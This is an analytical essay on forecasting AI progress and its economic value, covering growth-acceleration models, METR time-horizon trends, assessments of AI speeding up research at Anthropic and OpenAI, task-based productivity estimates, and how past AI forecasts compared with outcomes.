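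Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that growth rates rose in this way from the start of farming until the 20th century, and objected that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to establish it. This problem is serious because the acceleration is visible only over thousands of years, most of which have no census. In Yakovenko's dataset, everything before 1950 is a historical estimate.

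The objection is consistent with a different history, in which growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped a few times, as it did when industry arose. A forecaster who accepts that history would expect another jump only if something new caused it. Roodman replied that B doesn't have to equal 1, since any positive value produces accelerating growth. That is correct, but because the data are unreliable, zero is hard to rule out too. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

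The recent record is better measured and shows no acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Davidson argues that the old feedback needed population to rise with output, and that it broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore the feedback if it can do people's work, because an economy could then turn extra output into extra workers by building more computers. The forecast then depends on whether AI can replace labour, including the work of finding new ideas, and ancient population figures can't show this.

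### Time horizons that double faster and faster

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its forecasting model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when there would be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, each doubling of the horizon can require less progress than the last.

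Kwa observed in a January 2026 note for METR that changing the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", the parameter that controls this speed-up, can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR has little data on the parameter's value.

A simplified example shows why it has so much influence. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. The table gives the total time needed.

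| Each doubling's length, relative to the last | 6 doublings (64-fold) | 12 doublings (4,096-fold) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 31 months | 86 months | never |
| 100% | 24 months | 48 months | never |
| 90% | 19 months | 29 months | 40 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 19 months | 20 months |

The recent data can hardly distinguish the second row from the third. Three doublings take 12 months in the second and just under 11 in the third, and the 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spanned more than three doublings.

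The last column has another awkward property, which critics of the group's earlier model raised in 2025. The date when task length becomes infinite depends only on how long the next doubling takes and how quickly the doublings shorten. An AI that can manage one-second tasks and one that can manage week-long tasks both reach that point in 40 months, so measuring today's ability more accurately does little to improve the forecast.

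Kwa does think there is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate. An AI that could do everything people can would be able to complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. But this argument doesn't determine when doubling times would start to shorten, or how fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of ability and scoring how well each curve predicted later data, mainly over the following six months. Three measures had sped up: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

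The best fit of the three was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was about two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice matters greatly for a long forecast because a single change of slope leads to faster exponential growth in time horizons, while a hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time.

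The AI Futures Project has changed its inputs as data arrived. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

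By August the group wanted a different measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement over acceleration led to "vastly different predictions". They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. That speedup is closer to the mechanism but harder to measure.

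### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gives the most direct public evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

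| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

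METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

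Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny lists algorithmic progress estimates and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this largely on trust, though METR's access makes its judgement better evidence than an outsider's guess.

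People are already restating the finding more loosely. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an AP story carried by Scripps News, reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the 19-month baseline.

One year of faster progress might also be a single jump, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support that reading, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but a new, steeper straight line would also fit the data.

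### From twice the progress to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used three conversion steps to calculate how much AI must be speeding up researchers to double the overall rate of progress.

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. Cotra estimates that methods must be improving about two to three times as fast.
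2. Researchers need compute for experiments, too. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have grown by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's answer. This is weak confirmation, since people can easily misjudge their own productivity and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the second step, where Cotra gives labour an exponent of 0.5. The same acceleration requires 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour if the exponent is 0.7, and 10 to 39 times as much if it is 0.3.

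Cotra then considers what happens if the process compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further, who then produce better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra states that this depends on the acceleration compounding, which METR did not measure.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The update focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

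| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Growth in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

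The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. A forecast of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 therefore has to assume that the recent pace will continue and that the chosen metric measures what research requires, but it doesn't have to assume hyperbolic growth. The methods are not independent, though, because several use data from the same company.

The full model includes the feedback, and its early date is sensitive to when the speed-up began. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the speed-up be only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because this ruled out such rapid growth.

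All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The second forecast depends much more than the first on progress continuing to accelerate after AI takes over the research.

### The feedback loop in three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates evidence that AI will soon automate research from evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson sees a strong case for the first and a moderate one for the second. The loop has three stages:

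1. Better AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds up to more total research effort, even if the supply of compute stays fixed.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

A simple model combines the stages, with A as the efficiency of AI methods. Research labour grows as A^p, total effort grows as labour raised to the power q, and the difficulty of finding new improvements grows as A^β. If compute is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(pq − β), so pq − β plays the same role here as B in the model of the world economy. The values below are invented.

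| p (stage 1) | q (stage 2) | β (stage 3) | pq − β | Each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 84% as long |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | equally long |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 104% as long |

The first row leads to infinity and the last to a gradual slowdown, although they differ only in how much adding labour helps when compute is scarce.

Stage 1 has the best evidence. At Anthropic, a moderate rise in the ECI coincided with a large rise in the amount of research work AI could do. Davidson considers the case for this stage much stronger than he did before METR's report.

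The evidence on stage 2 is mixed. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, under which extra labour would have made little difference. But Davidson thinks compute could still become limiting later. Some new methods may also pay off only at larger scales, as transformers did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In that case, research would slow down if training compute stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had.

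Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla scaling law, expects full automation much later than the AI Futures Project does, and this stage is central to the disagreement. Erdil has argued that researchers learn what works from experiments, and that a company can't multiply its experiments just by adding researchers. METR's result weakens this argument as an account of the past year. The argument could still hold for a company whose AI already does most of the thinking, because any further labour would have to rely on the same limited supply of experiments.

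Davidson revised stage 3 upward only slightly. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without more effort. The less of the acceleration a forecaster attributes to AI, the more productive ordinary research must have become. But easy improvements can run out, and one year of data can't show how quickly the next ones will become harder to find.

Davidson concludes that the loop "could go either way", and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. The population forecast also relied on a feedback loop, and the forecast failed because one link in that loop stopped holding while the population totals still matched the curve. An AI forecaster who expects each doubling to come sooner than the last needs separate evidence for each of the three stages, especially for how much extra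 labour can achieve without extra compute.

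## From capability to economic value

Forecasting the economic value of AI takes more than a correct forecast of its capabilities. An AI that passes a test may fail at the messier workplace version of the same task, and checking its work may take longer than doing the task without it. Popular growth laws often leave out these differences between capability and value.

### Altman's "Three Observations"

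Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked AI spending to value in a few sentences of his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

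Altman's claim about cost is the easiest to check. His tenfold figure is near the slow end of the 9-fold to 900-fold range that Epoch AI measured. He compared it with Moore's law, which he stated as "2x every 18 months", a rate Moore said he never gave.

The other two claims are harder to test because intelligence has no agreed unit, but they can be combined. If intelligence rises by one point for every tenfold increase in resources, the claim about value becomes a claim about how much value those resources produce. The table compares three hypothetical rules for how value grows with intelligence.

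| Resources | Intelligence | Value doubles with each point | Value rises tenfold with each point | Super-exponential value, 2^(I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 16 | 10,000 | 65,536 |

Value grows exponentially with intelligence under the first two rules, but it keeps pace with spending only under the second. Under the super-exponential rule, value eventually outgrows any fixed power of resources, including the square in Metcalfe's law. But the first three tenfold increases leave value below spending, and only the fourth pays off. Super-exponential growth alone therefore doesn't justify the next round of investment. An investor also needs to know the constants, which Altman's essay doesn't give.

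The next table puts the six questions to both claims and to Metcalfe's law.

| Question | Intelligence as the log of resources | Super-exponential value | Metcalfe's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Loss on text, a proxy for intelligence | None | Possible links, a proxy for value |
| Rival curves | Researchers usually fit loss with a power law, under which gains shrink | No data to fit | n³ and n log n fit some companies better |
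| Other periods and data | Good support for loss, weaker for test scores | No test | The best exponent changed with the period |
| Mechanism | More compute and data lower the loss | More reliable AI can finish larger projects | Users gain from reaching each other |
| Reach | "Arbitrary amounts of money" | No stated limit | No limit in the popular version |
| Conversion steps | From loss to useful ability | From ability to finished work, then to what it is worth | From links to use, then to revenue |

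Value could plausibly rise faster than ability. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of such projects, one at 90% finishes 35%, and one at 99% finishes 90%. Going from 80% to 90% on single steps more than triples the number of finished projects. But the gains must end once nearly every project succeeds, so this mechanism produces an S-curve with a steep middle.

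Altman's claim about value has the same weakness as Metcalfe's law, since both tie value to something countable without measuring the value itself. People used both to argue for spending ahead of revenue, though Metcalfe's slide at least compared value with cost. Rising revenue at AI companies wouldn't establish that Altman's claim is right, because, as with Facebook's revenue per user, it could have several causes that grow at the same time.

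### From benchmarks to the workplace

In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizons projected in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies.

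The benchmark side of this comparison is itself an estimate. Naam took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and converted it into the horizon METR would be expected to measure. Horizons have grown exponentially while the index has risen more steadily, so a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in its estimated horizon.

OpenAI's data come from its *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main results, the shares of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human effort, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

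Those shares are enough for a rough check on Naam. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's type of success curve to OpenAI's two results for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
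| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the rough figure of 16 minutes supports the claim that workplace horizons are short. It also fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. Whether workplace progress looks slow therefore depends heavily on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

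The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% figure, because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes.

The gap in level is also large at 50%. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, 18 times the October estimate, although OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models for some of their work.

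Naam responds to three objections. One is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment doesn't work. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes, twice the estimate in the table. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about sevenfold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

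The ECI may also be the wrong index for this purpose. A direct comparison would be to run the same models on METR's tasks and on a sample of OpenAI's delegated work, and to time people on both.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This matters most for Naam's larger ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with that of the best model from any company. Naam put that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Comparing each company's internal results with its own models cuts the ratios to 33 and 41. About a factor of four therefore comes from comparing different companies' models, and is not evidence of a difference between benchmarks and real work.

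The choice of tasks also complicates the trend. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a company delegated equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also respond to better agents by giving them harder work, which would hide real progress.

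Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, found that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled. The companies may differ, but the two assessments also measured different things. A company can improve its benchmark scores faster while the whole process of producing a new model takes about as long as before.

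### Whether more agents create more value

In his essay, Altman asks readers to imagine an AI agent that works like a junior software engineer, and then 1,000 or a million of them. If Metcalfe's law applied to these agents, their value would be proportional to the number of possible links between them. Eight agents have 28 possible links and 80 have 3,160, so the larger team would be worth about 113 times as much.

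The software manager Fred Brooks used the same count for the opposite purpose in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because every pair of workers who have to coordinate adds work. Counting links can't show whether their benefits outweigh that work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of AI agents used to develop applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Beyond eight agents, doubling the team therefore more than doubled its total token use. The experiment didn't measure value, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it finished sooner or produced better software.

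*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared the performance of a single agent with that of four kinds of team, including one in which agents worked independently and one in which a central agent coordinated the rest. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using the same tools, prompts and compute. More capable models performed better under every arrangement, but coordination helped only when it suited the task. Central coordination raised performance by about 81% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning problems whose steps depend on each other, teams did as much as 70% worse than a single agent.

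Metcalfe's law implies that adding a link never reduces value, so the planning results rule it out as a general law for agents. They don't show that large teams are useless, because Kim and colleagues held compute constant to isolate the effect of organisation, whereas a company that adds agents usually adds compute too. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) offers the better approach of treating agents like employees of a growing firm and comparing the benefit of one more with its full cost, including maintenance. The result depends on the task and the size of the existing team, so no single exponent would fit every case.

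Counting agents' working hours can mislead in the same way. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort" for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful adds a full day of effort but no output.

OpenAI's later survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring value. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person is about 1.7 times as productive. Counting each agent-workday as a human workday would instead give a factor of 4.1. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but the gap between these figures shows how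 much one loosely chosen word can inflate a forecast.

### Estimates of economic growth

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by breaking work into tasks. When the changes are small, the gain in productivity is approximately

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

where each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate the gain over ten years:

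1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, gave a much higher estimate in the bank's *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* (2024). He expected AI to eventually automate 25% of work tasks and to raise US productivity by 9% over ten years. He didn't use Acemoglu's formula, but the two forecasts can be put in the same terms.

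| Factor | Acemoglu | Briggs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Share of those that companies automate | 23% | 100% (implied) | 4.3 |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 14.4% | 36% (implied) | 2.5 |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.66% | 9% | 14 |

The two economists nearly agree about what AI could do. Most of the 14-fold gap between their estimates comes from different assumptions about what share of the possible uses will be worth paying for within ten years. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from a study of computer vision, in which systems often need costly customisation for each workplace. A language model can do many different tasks without that expense, and the price of using one has fallen steeply, so 23% may well be too low. But the other economist's figure of 100% makes no allowance for companies that adopt AI slowly or never find it worthwhile.

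The cost saving is uncertain too. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 14% gain among customer-support workers and a 40% time saving on writing tasks. These experiments used early chatbots to help people with their work, while the agents of 2026 often do a whole task alone.

OpenAI's figures for 2026 can show how success rates turn into savings. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the person has to do the whole task after a failure. If briefing the agent and checking its result take half an hour, the person spends 2.1 hours on average, which saves 29% of their time. If briefing and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. With an 80% success rate and half an hour of briefing and checking, the person would save 63%. These savings exclude the cost of the agent. In October, the median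 OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day, at the prices the company charges customers.

Anthropic provides better evidence on how quickly companies hand over work. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relied partly on Claude's own ratings. The rise suggests that adoption can be very fast in the right conditions. But Anthropic's staff build the technology and work mostly on computers, so the figure isn't a guide to adoption in hospitals or on building sites. The rate also can't continue for long, because the share doubled at least every six weeks and two more doublings would take it past 100%.

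Moderate changes to Acemoglu's factors make a large difference. If companies automate half of the exposed tasks and the saving on each one doubles, the ten-year gain rises from 0.66% to 2.9%. A forecaster might instead keep the original values but be 95% confident only that each of the three factors is between half and twice its stated value. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the total gain is 0.2% to 2.2%, or a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. The range would be wider if the errors tend to go the same way, and they probably do, because cheaper and more reliable AI would raise both the number of tasks worth automating and the saving on each.

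The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. Altman writes that faster scientific progress may surpass every other effect of AI, and a new drug or material could create value that doesn't appear as a saving on those tasks. A task-based estimate can therefore be too low even if all its factors are right. To include this effect, a forecaster would need to estimate how much AI speeds up research and how much of the economy's growth comes from that research. Acemoglu's three factors include neither.

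## How trend-based AI forecasts have turned out

Since early 2025, people who distrusted AI trend lines mostly haven't made better forecasts than those who trusted them, even though short records, disputed measurements and rival curves are good reasons for distrust. Most forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores and revenue, but several well-known forecasts were too high.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

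In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with events up to October 2026 and ranked the groups that made them. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

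Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
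| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

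Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd scored the forecasts informally, comparing central forecasts with outcomes and checking whether the outcomes fell inside Todd's own stated ranges, which they did for three of five forecasts. A formal scoring rule would also have rewarded or penalised each group for its confidence. The ranking of groups is therefore one participant's judgement, based on a handful of questions, mostly about AI's capabilities and sales. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

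Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 16% after 18 months. Someone who sees only the rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will forecast 8%.

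The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. One event can't prove a probability wrong, but this one is strong evidence against forecasts that put the likely date decades away.

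### Experts, superforecasters and simple extrapolation

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
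| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So these forecasters did not consistently underestimate new technology.

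Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. This is good evidence for simple rules, but many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would have forecast AI benchmarks very badly.

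The panel was still underestimating AI in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

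Extending the 1.5 hours to the end of the year with the old seven-month doubling time gives about 3.4 hours, almost exactly the experts' and superforecasters' answers, though they may have reached them another way. That doubling time was already out of date, because METR had published a four-month doubling time in January, which gives about 6.4 hours.

Todd's ranking of groups doesn't hold for every question in the survey. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Even extending the seven-month trend gives late 2027, earlier than either group's median.

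### A year of time-horizon forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra's median forecast was 24 because the recent trend might be faster (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

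Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise, but Cotra had other evidence. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

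Part of the reasoning was that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces and keep good records, they might complete much larger projects, and measured horizons would rise sharply. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

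The table compares these forecasts with others for the same date. The last row extends the horizon of Opus 4.5 at METR's January rate.

| Forecast | Made in | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, doubling every 170 days | August 2025 | about 18 hours |
| METR's long-run trend, as Greenblatt stated it | autumn 2025 | 16 hours |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
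| Cotra, revised | early 2026 | over 100 hours |
| Doubling every four months | January 2026 | about 47 hours |

By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, or one working week. That is 1.7 times Cotra's January median and at the top of the stated range, so the January forecast was too low but not absurd. The revised guess was more than twice the November figure. With a few weeks left in the year, the closest forecast is the one that extended the recent rate. METR changed its tasks during the year, so none of these comparisons is exact.

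### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made forecasting mistakes in both directions within about a year. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt had expected larger gains from scaling up reinforcement learning, and responded by lowering the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

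Then several models in a row beat Greenblatt's expectations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the probability for the end of 2028 to a little under 30%. Greenblatt's clearest error was on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now put the ratio at about 20. An AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep trying until it passes them. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt thought horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

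The probability fell by two-fifths and then nearly doubled, each time in response to a few months of results. Both changes were reasonable given the evidence, but they show that a forecast for 2029 can't rely much on the latest models.

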